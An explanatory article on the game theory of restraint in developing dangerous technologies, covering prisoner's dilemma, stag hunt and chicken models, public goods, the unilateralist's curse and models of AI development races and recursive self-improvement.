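# Collective action and restraint in developing dangerous technologies when some actors can capture private benefits

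## The basic game of private benefit and shared harm

Some technologies benefit whoever develops them but endanger many other people. A state that builds a new weapon gains military strength, while its neighbours share the danger of a war fought with it. A company that releases a powerful AI system earns the revenue, but people who never used the system may suffer if it fails. In game theory, a collective action problem arises when every member of a group would do better if all held back, yet each expects to do better by going ahead. Restraint here means not developing a technology, or developing it more slowly or under tighter limits than a purely self-interested developer would choose.

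The formal study of such problems goes back to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of the game later named the prisoner's dilemma (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). The economist Schelling (1973) extended the analysis to large groups in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He began with ice hockey players, who would not wear helmets individually, some out of vanity and some because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

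### The base model

Ten households live around a lake. Each can dump its rubbish in the water or haul it to a landfill farther away. Each household is a *player*, meaning anyone whose choice affects the outcome. With dangerous technologies, the players are companies, laboratories or governments. A player's *payoff* is its total gains minus its total losses. For a household, that is the time it saves minus the harm it suffers from dirtier water.

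The saved time is the household's *private benefit*, b. Its rubbish spoils the water for all ten households, including its own, and the *total harm*, H, is the sum of their losses. The *harm share*, s, is the fraction of H that the dumper bears itself, which is a tenth if the water is equally dirty for everyone. The neighbours bear the rest, (1 − s)H, which is the *external harm*. When the harm is uncertain, H is an expected value, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts as 10.

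Economists call a side effect on other people an *externality*. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside it. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver gains by moving to the left. An equilibrium need not be good for the players in it.

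An actor that considers only its own payoff develops a technology when b > sH, and the group suffers a net loss when b < H. Self-interest therefore leads the actor to develop a technology at a net loss to the group when sH < b < H. If b is below sH, self-interest already stops the actor. If b is above H, the benefit exceeds the total harm, though those harmed may still object to who receives it.

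Suppose there are ten equal actors, with b = 3, H = 10 and s = 0.1. Each gains 3 from developing and bears only 1 of the harm it causes, so all ten develop. Each then bears 1 from each of the ten developments and ends at 3 − 10 = −7. If all ten had held back, each would have ended at 0. But an actor that stopped alone would do worse, giving up 3 to avoid 1 and ending at −9.

Whether actors develop the technology depends on how many share the harm. If b stays at 3 and H at 10 but only three actors split the harm equally, each bears 3.33 from its own development, more than the benefit of 3, and holds back without any agreement. With four actors, each bears only 2.5, so all four develop. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that when the private gain and the total harm are fixed and each actor bears about 1/N of the harm, the temptation grows with N.

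Restraint can still be worthwhile when only some actors take part. Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if everybody else carries on, and he called its size k. In the ten-actor example, k is 4. If four actors abstain, each of them suffers only six units of harm and ends up at −6, compared with −7 if nobody abstains. Three abstainers would only break even. The six who carry on do better still, at 3 − 6 = −3, and any one of the four could move from −6 to −4 by leaving the group, so the coalition is unstable even though it benefits all its members.

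### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt

The ten-actor example is a prisoner's dilemma, but other dangerous technologies produce other games. Four payoffs distinguish these games. A player gets R if everyone holds back, T if it alone develops the technology, S if it alone holds back, and P if everyone develops it. The table takes its prisoner's dilemma numbers from the ten-actor example, assuming the other nine actors all make the same choice, and its chicken and stag hunt numbers from *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026).

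| Game | Order of payoffs | R, T, S, P | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 0, 2, −9, −7 | Everyone develops |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 0, 1, −1, −10 | One develops and the other holds back |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P, both > S | 3, 2, 0, 1 | Everyone holds back, or everyone develops |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) counts only 12 strategically distinct symmetric two-player games, and these three are among the six that game theorists have studied most.

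A technology produces a prisoner's dilemma when each development adds harm and the developer bears less of that added harm than it gains. Each actor then does better by developing, whatever the others do. Dasdan proved that, for identical actors, universal development is the only equilibrium and leaves everyone worse off exactly when two conditions hold: each actor does better by developing whatever the rest do, and everyone prefers universal restraint to universal development. Unequal actors can reach the same outcome under weaker conditions. In a two-player example from Dasdan, one player prefers to hold back if the other does, but the other does better by developing in either case. Both develop and receive a payoff of 1 each, whereas mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

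Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It describes a technology that the world can survive if one actor develops it but not if two do, because the second development adds far more harm than the first. Each actor wants to be the one that goes ahead, but prefers to hold back if it is sure that the other will not. If neither can tell what the other will do, in equilibrium each chooses at random. With the payoffs in the table, each driver swerves with 90% probability, which leaves a 1% chance of a crash. Vaccination in a large population is similar. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) points out that a person has little reason to get vaccinated if the people around them are vaccinated and a strong reason if they are not, so some people get vaccinated and others do not.

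In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Holding back from developing a technology is like hunting the stag, because it is each player's best choice if the others do the same and a poor one otherwise. The game fits technologies for which a single developer could cause most of the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that one polluter would spoil.

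Experts can disagree about which game a technology produces. Dasdan records that political scientists have modelled arms races in two ways. In one, a state is safer armed whatever its rivals do, and in the other, it wants arms only if it expects its rivals to have them. What the players know can also change the game. In experiments on climate negotiations, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that a known danger threshold turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which cooperation to stay below the threshold was virtually assured. This held even when the players were uncertain how bad crossing the threshold would be, but uncertainty about where it lay put them back in a prisoner's dilemma. That is because one more step near a known threshold is decisive, whereas each step towards an unknown one only shifts the odds a little, and the actor who takes it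 bears only part of the extra danger. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. Behaviour in their laboratory changed sharply around that level.

### Whether harms add up

The base model assumes that ten developments do ten times the harm of one. This is a reasonable approximation when each carries its own small, independent risk. If each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 9.6%, and it falls by about 0.9 percentage points if one of them stops.

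Sometimes, though, the uncertainty is about a fact common to all the developers. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole, or a lump of exotic matter that would swallow ordinary matter. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* ruled these mechanisms out on well-established physical grounds. If the laws of physics had allowed such a disaster, one collider would have been about as dangerous as ten, so a laboratory that switched off its machine while nine others ran would not have protected itself or anyone else.

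Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, treat death, bankruptcy and nuclear meltdown as events whose second occurrence adds nothing or is too terrible to contemplate. Their earlier paper worked out how this affects airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. An unscreened bag can explode on the airline that accepted it, or on another airline after a transfer. Suppose an airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags, an unscreened rival adds a 20% chance of the same loss, and screening costs 95. If the rival screens, screening saves the airline an expected 100, so it screens. If the rival does not, screening saves only 80, because there is a 20% chance that the rival's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway, so the airline does not screen. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both airlines screen, at a cost of 95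 each, and one where neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each.

Taking care may be worth less to each actor when more of its neighbours are careless. In a computer network where one infected machine can infect all the rest, Kunreuther and Heal found that the value of protecting a single machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. By the same logic, one actor's care can make care more worthwhile for others. Once one of the two airlines commits to screening, the other gains by following. When airlines are unequal, a single important one can sometimes lead all the others to screen.

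### Recursive self-improvement as a test case

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) applies these distinctions to a current dispute about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In RSI, an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, one framing of the problem was a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started the process, but each company or country gains by starting it. Some participants rejected that framing, and Conitzer examines when it holds.

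His game has two players. A player who starts RSI gets a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to each player, including itself. In the terms of the base model, b = 1, sH = r and H = 2r. If the risks add up, the dilemma exists only when r < 1 < 2r, or 1/2 < r < 1. The table lists one player's payoffs at the values he chose, and for r = 3/4 when the risks do not add up.

| r | Do the risks add up? | Both start | Start alone | Hold back alone | Neither starts | Result |
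|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither starts |
| 3/4 | No | 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Both start and both gain |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Stag hunt |

At r = 1/4 the order of payoffs is T > P > R > S, which *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies as the game Deadlock. Both players do better if both develop than if both hold back. But the payoffs from a single round can be misleading if danger builds up over many rounds. In that paper's race, two players who always choose the unsafe option would collect 68 each if nothing went wrong, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe. Once the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13%, the safe pair has the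 higher expected payoff, even though the unsafe option still gives more in each round.

At r = 3/2, with risks that add up, RSI is a net loss even for the player who starts it. People who believe that the danger is this large, and that everyone sees it, should not expect a race. The prisoner's dilemma arises only when the danger, relative to the benefit, is large enough to make mutual development worse than mutual restraint but small enough that each player would still go ahead alone. Conitzer sets the benefit of the other player's RSI at zero. If a rival's success did separate harm to the other player, whether or not that player also developed RSI, the dilemma would start at a lower r.

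The dilemma disappears when a second development adds a benefit but no further risk. At r = 3/4, both players then start and both gain. Likewise, in the ten-actor example, if one development does all the harm that ten would do, each actor ends at 3 − 1 = 2 instead of −7. But bystanders can still lose. If H is 100 and each of the ten developers bears 1% of it, the developers still get 2 each, while bystanders lose 90 in total.

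When r is above 1, the non-additive game is a stag hunt, which Conitzer illustrates with two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. If the material is that flammable, a single candle in either flat will burn the whole house down. Neither tenant would light one if living there alone. But if one tenant is already burning candles, the other is no safer for going without, so both may light them. Conitzer finds this equilibrium crazy, since the natural starting point is an unlit house. His best explanation is habit: the tenants got used to lighting small, harmless candles, and kept expecting each other to light candles when only big ones were for sale. AI companies may likewise expect one another to press on with RSI because they have always pressed on with weaker systems.

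Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between the harms adding fully and not adding at all. If the second development adds half as much harm as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a stag hunt for r between 1 and 2. Above 2, each player holds back whatever the other does. If the second development adds three times as much harm as the first, the game is chicken for r between 1/3 and 1. People who disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma are therefore largely disagreeing about how large the danger is relative to the benefit and how much of the danger the next developer adds.

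Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what could help. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Trust is the clearest example, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will hold back still gains by developing. In Conitzer's stag hunt, holding back is the better choice once the player's confidence that the other will hold back exceeds 1/r. This threshold falls as the shared danger grows, from two-thirds at r = 3/2 to one in ten at r = 10.

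When there are more players, an actor must be even more confident that each of the others will hold back. If the ten actors face a non-additive harm of H = 50, each stands to lose 5 for a benefit of 3. Holding back makes sense for an actor only if it sees at least a 60% chance that all nine others will do the same. If the nine decide independently, it must be about 94.5% sure that each one will hold back.

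## Restraint as a public good, and how its failure differs from honest misjudgement

An actor that holds back from developing a dangerous technology gives up a private benefit, but everyone the technology would have harmed gains, including rivals that keep developing it. In the ten-actor example, an actor that holds back gives up a benefit of 3 and prevents harm of 1 to itself and 9 in total to the other nine. Restraint is therefore a *public good*, something that benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help provide it. Public goods invite *free riding*, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. How much free riding to expect depends partly on how individual contributions combine.

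### Mutual restraint and other public goods

The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) classifies the public goods that concern whole countries by what their supply depends on. The table follows the version reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI.

| Kind of good | Supply depends on | Examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
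| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear testing | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time and for oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part |

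A country able to deflect an asteroid would gain more from doing so than it would spend, so it would probably act even if nobody else helped to pay. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Limiting climate change takes effort from many countries, though small ones such as Monaco can stay out with little effect. Mutual restraint needs no shared budget, because countries only have to agree on what none of them will do, but each gives up the benefit of doing it. A country that renounces nuclear weapons saves the cost of building them but loses a deterrent.

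Barrett's main example of successful restraint is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, even though nuclear powers have fought non-nuclear states and a strike would sometimes have brought a military advantage. According to AI Impacts' summary of his analysis, a government has to weigh that advantage against a severe loss of reputation and, in the extreme case, the end of the taboo and a nuclear war. The state that uses the weapon suffers the loss of reputation itself, which directly reduces its private benefit.

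The term "mutual restraint" describes what each country must do, but not how countries' restraint combines. If harms add up, restraint works like an aggregate-effort good, because the outcome depends on the total restraint of all countries. If a single development could do all the harm, restraint is a weakest-link good, because the outcome depends on the least restrained country.

A project can also involve more than one kind of public good. AI Impacts considered a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It classed the technical problem of making such a system safe as a single best effort, since one country's solution could serve everyone, and it expected governments to make a substantial attempt if they were not racing each other. It classed not seizing the benefits for one's own country as mutual restraint. If governments fear that their rivals will seize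 the benefits, they may race and neglect the safety work that one of them would otherwise have done.

Restraint is a public good only if the technology does more harm than good. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of *Why Cooperate?* argues that Barrett stretches the idea by treating worldwide bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods. Many people have no informed opinion on these techniques, and the pessimistic medical forecasts Barrett cites may become obsolete. The concept appeals to Anomaly because it covers outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. The criticism matters for any new technology whose H is disputed. People who think b exceeds H will see a ban as a loss, and theories of free riding cannot settle that disagreement.

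### The weakest link

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what individuals provided. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) examined two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest individual contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both with a city's defences. A single wall may protect the city only as well as its lowest point, but if there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

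Hirshleifer expected weakest-link goods to suffer much less from free riding. If a resident leaves his section of the wall low, his neighbours cannot make up for it by building theirs higher. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which players contributed in turn. As theory predicted, free riding was least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule.

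Varian's model shows what this optimism assumes. Suppose ten laboratories hold a dangerous pathogen, and the chance of a leak depends on the least careful of them. If that laboratory takes x units of care, the probability of a leak is e^(−x), so each added unit reduces the risk by less than the one before. Each unit costs a laboratory c, and each laboratory gains v if no leak occurs. A laboratory therefore wants to add care until the probability falls to c/v, provided the others do the same. If c = 1 and v = 10 for all ten, that probability is 10%, and they would choose the same level if they decided together. Varian found that the self-interested and jointly best levels coincide for any number of identical actors.

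Now suppose one laboratory has a stake of only 2. It stops adding precautions at a leak probability of 50%, and the other nine have no reason to be more careful, since their extra care would not reduce the danger. If the ten had decided together, they would have chosen about 11%. The actor with the lowest ratio of stake to cost determines how safe everyone is. Safety tends to fall as more actors join, because any newcomer may be the least careful yet.

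With dangerous technologies, such an actor is likely to exist. A developer's gain from preventing an accident, v, is the harm it would have borne itself, so v is small for a developer with a small share of the harm. The cost of care, c, includes any profit the developer would have made by skipping care and selling sooner. That profit can be even larger in a race, which Polborn models as a contest with a weakest link. If c exceeds v, the developer takes no care, and in the laboratory example a leak becomes certain whatever the other nine do.

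Even ten identical, careful laboratories may neglect people outside the group. If bystanders stand to lose nine times as much as the laboratories do, the best leak probability for everyone together is 1%, but the laboratories still stop reducing it at 10%. They may take even less care than that, because no laboratory gains by being more careful than the rest, so any lower level of care is also an equilibrium if all ten choose it. Varian regards the safest equilibrium as the natural one because all the players prefer it. But Barbieri and Malueg showed in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when actors do not know each other's costs.

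### The free driver

One country could cool the planet for everybody by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. Barrett classed geoengineering as a single best effort, alongside asteroid defence. But everyone wants a dangerous asteroid deflected, whereas countries may disagree about whether, and how much, to cool the planet. Solar geoengineering might damage the ozone layer and change regional weather. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a rough cost estimate of eight billion dollars a year, which many countries could afford alone.

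Weitzman calls the country that wants the most geoengineering the *free driver*. In his model, each country has a preferred level, acting costs nothing, and no country can undo another's action. The outcome is the highest level any country wants. If five equally populous countries prefer levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the world gets 10. The other four countries wanted less, but their own restraint does not lower the level. One willing actor is enough to produce this outcome, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma every actor is tempted to go ahead.

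As a remedy, Weitzman proposes a vote in which raising the level requires a large majority. Suppose that each unit of geoengineering above a country's preferred level harms that country three times as much as each unit below it. Total harm is then lowest at the level countries would vote to keep if an increase needed three-quarters of the votes and a decrease needed one-quarter. In the five-country example, that level is 1, because four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three would vote to go on to 2 and only one to return to 0.

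Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, since international votes have rarely had binding force. His free driver may understand that the others object. The vote identifies a better level but gives the free driver no reason to accept it.

### Why states coordinate well and enforce badly

Barrett has long argued that negotiators ask countries to do what they do worst. In the Earth Institute's *Don't Be Bewitched by Paris Climate Change Deal* (2016), he said, "Countries are good at coordination, and not so good at volunteering".

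States are free to stay out of treaties, and no world government can punish them for it. The other members can threaten to resume the harmful activity, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too. Suppose the ten actors have agreed to hold back and one deserts. The deserter now has 2 and the other nine have −1 each. If the nine retaliate by developing the technology as well, each of them falls to −7, so the deserter can expect them not to retaliate. Free riding is only part of the difficulty. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* adds that a country may refuse to cut its emissions without an assurance that others will cut theirs.

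Coordination needs much less enforcement, because each country wants to do what the others are doing. In one of Barrett's examples, a treaty reduced the oil that tankers released at sea by setting a technical standard. The standard became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted it.

A treaty can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game by restricting trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. In the ten-actor example, an actor that deserts the agreement gains 3 and bears 1 of the added harm, so it comes out 2 ahead. Suppose that each member refuses to trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.3 per member and costs the members nothing. With nine other members, a deserter would lose 2.7 in trade, so it stays in. With only three members, an outsider loses just 0.9 and has no reason to join. Joining pays once there are seven members,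 and after that the agreement sustains itself. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett gives the example of India, which joined the Protocol in 1992 as its potential trading market shrank.

Anomaly accepts this explanation but thinks it is incomplete. Industry had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive. In the base model, b was small for the ozone-damaging chemicals, so a moderate trade penalty could outweigh it. A technology expected to bring military dominance or enormous profits would need a much larger penalty, which the members might not be willing to impose.

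### Known and unknown danger thresholds

A danger threshold can deter actors from leaving an agreement, as a trade penalty can, if everybody knows where the threshold lies and staying below it requires only a small sacrifice compared with the loss from crossing it. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, analyses a game in which six players hold €40 each and must contribute €120 in total, or face a 90% chance of losing what they have left. A treaty could ask each to pay €20. If one player withdrew, the other five would do best to cut their total contribution to €84, knowing that the sixth would then pay the missing €36 to avert the disaster. The player who withdrew would keep €4 instead of €20, so nobody withdraws.

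When actors don't know where the threshold is, this incentive largely disappears. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. With a known threshold of 150 chips, a player whose nine partners had bought 15 each could prevent that loss by spending €6. In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, and each extra chip in that range cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the buyer, who paid €1 for it after buying all ten €0.10 chips.

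Eighteen of 20 groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold. When they did not, disaster was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. Players who knew the threshold almost always bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who did not know it bought fewer.

Better science might therefore help, but only if it locates the threshold quite precisely. In later one-round games by Barrett and Dannenberg, 40% of groups succeeded when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, and none did when the range was 140 to 160 or wider. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested warnings that arrived halfway through a ten-round game. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% raised that much, compared with 30% when it could be anywhere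 from $0 to $240, with an average of $120. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–132 increased the 30% to 70%, while a vaguer one increased it only to 40%. Each condition had only ten groups, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although the narrow warning clearly increased contributions.

Space debris and antibiotic resistance also have tipping points that nobody can locate exactly. In such cases, fear of the disaster gives the group a stronger reason to hold back but does little to change what is in each member's own interest.

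### The unilateralist's curse

The actors considered so far go ahead because others bear most of the harm. An actor can also go ahead because it honestly believes that a harmful project is good for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which every member cares only about the common good and can carry out the project alone. In the base model's terms, such an actor compares b with all of H instead of only its own share, but it may misestimate them.

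Suppose the project would do more harm than good, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, this is 41% with five actors and 65% with ten. The risk exists even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common, because the most optimistic actor can go ahead however cautious the others are. Similarly, the winner of an auction is likely to have overestimated the prize, because the highest bidder wins.

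In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported about two dozen rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb, confided in colleagues and, in the paper's account, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

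The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If a treaty needs every signatory's approval, the most pessimistic signatory decides whether it passes. One government's honest mistake could therefore block a shared rule on a dangerous technology, even if every government wanted what was best for the world.

### Remedies for honest error

Actors can start by sharing their data and reasoning. This may resolve the disagreement, but it is not always possible. The actors may not know who else could carry out the project, and when the project is to publish a dangerous discovery, sharing the details may itself cause the harm.

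An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else who considered it decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make actors in a simple case where both the true value of projects and the errors in judging them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, above 1. To do this calculation, an actor needs to know roughly how many others are in the same position, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out such reasoning in practice.

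A simpler course is to let the group decide, while each member remains free to disagree. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would bring the chance of error back to one person's 10%. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Groups can also defer to existing laws or create a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which led to broad agreement on guidelines.

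A vote requires deciding who should take part. Limiting it to those able to carry out the project excludes the people it would affect. It also excludes anyone who never acquired the means to pursue the project because they thought it a bad idea, which biases the vote towards going ahead.

### Is unilateral action usually good?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back too much, so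 a general rule of deference would slow progress everywhere. It also argues that in fields such as weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning loners play only a minor part.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a wider electorate might well have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. If so, removing the curse would help only where that deference has faded, as they think it may have in science. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), adds that humanity may have been lucky. If most of the historical cases were part of one large bet on science and innovation, a long run of good results is weaker evidence than it seems.

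The historical objection is weaker for technologies that could cause irreversible harm. Most of the essay's heroes defied a group to prevent harm, and one of them, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, did so by holding back when he treated a warning of incoming missiles as a false alarm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. The curse matters where no such safeguard would catch an optimist's mistake before it does damage. Armstrong singles out small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

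### When private benefit biases judgement

Greed and error are separate causes of harm, but greed can lead to error, because people who would profit from a technology have a motive to believe that it is safe. Armstrong's example is gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities to study them. When critics challenged such work on influenza, he writes, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. He considers it natural that they defended their own field, but these methods were designed for ordinary research, not for work with a small chance of disaster.

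If private benefit doubles each actor's chance of misjudging a harmful project, from 10% to 20%, the chance that someone goes ahead rises from 41% to 67% with five actors, and from 65% to 89% with ten. At the 20% error rate, a majority vote among five actors would be wrong only about 6% of the time, but voting helps only while most voters are more likely to be right than wrong. If the prospect of profit raises each voter's chance of error to 60%, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, and the group would do better to let one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Competitors who would all profit from the same technology are likely to be biased in the same direction, so a vote that includes people with nothing to gain is safer.

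Sharing information does not produce restraint when actors are motivated by private gain. In the ten-actor example, all ten develop even if everyone knows the figures. Better information can even make matters worse. An actor that wrongly expected to bear 4 of the harm in return for a benefit of 3 would hold back until it learned that its share was smaller. Deferring to a group vote fails for a similar reason. All ten would vote for universal restraint, but each would then gain 2 by ignoring the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a nation that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to proceed whatever the outcome. They suggest that the other nations might reasonably exclude it from the vote, but that would not stop the project.

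Outsiders can find it difficult to distinguish self-interest from honest misjudgement, because a developer that profits from a technology may sincerely believe it is safe or may only say so. The developer's response to rising estimates of the total harm, H, offers some evidence. A developer that cares about everyone stops once H exceeds b, which is 3 in the ten-actor example. A purely self-interested one continues until its own tenth of the harm exceeds 3, which happens when H exceeds 30.

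## Races in which the benefit goes to whoever is ahead

In the ten-actor example, developing the technology gives an actor a benefit of 3 whatever the other nine do. But many benefits depend on being ahead. A patent goes to the first inventor, customers choose the best product, and a new weapon matters most while the enemy lacks it. In a *contest*, an actor's chance of winning a prize, or its share of the prize, depends on its strength relative to its rivals.

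Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 6. With equally good products, each expects to get 3. Either can improve its product by dropping a safety precaution, but this adds 1 to the expected harm that each company suffers. If only one drops it, that company gets 5 of the market and is left with 4 after the harm, while the careful company gets 1 and is left with 0. If both drop it, they still split the market evenly, and each is left with 3 − 2 = 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies drop the precaution even though both would be better off if neither did.

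In the base model, a technology benefits the group as a whole when b exceeds H. Taking customers from a rival cannot benefit the group, because the rival loses whatever the company gains. The two companies share 6 in every case, so any harm is a net loss for the pair. An actor that holds back when its rival does not bears part of the harm and also loses part of the prize.

### Cutting safety to finish first

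*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of such a race, and several later papers build on it. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

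Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, regardless of how many rivals it has. But the extra risk matters to the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Each new rival therefore gives every team less reason to be careful. In equilibrium the safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

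Information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities. The more capable team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, which is the highest it can choose without giving the other team a reason to undercut it. It therefore takes almost no precautions when the teams are nearly equal in capability. If e = 0.5, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster.

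Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which the winner has promised to donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the leader in the last example would donate half, and all the teams value donated profits only slightly less than their own, with an enmity of 0.2 towards the donation. Losing then matters less, and the enmity that drives the race falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader's safety level rises to 0.72, which cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 28%. Despite the donation, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47.

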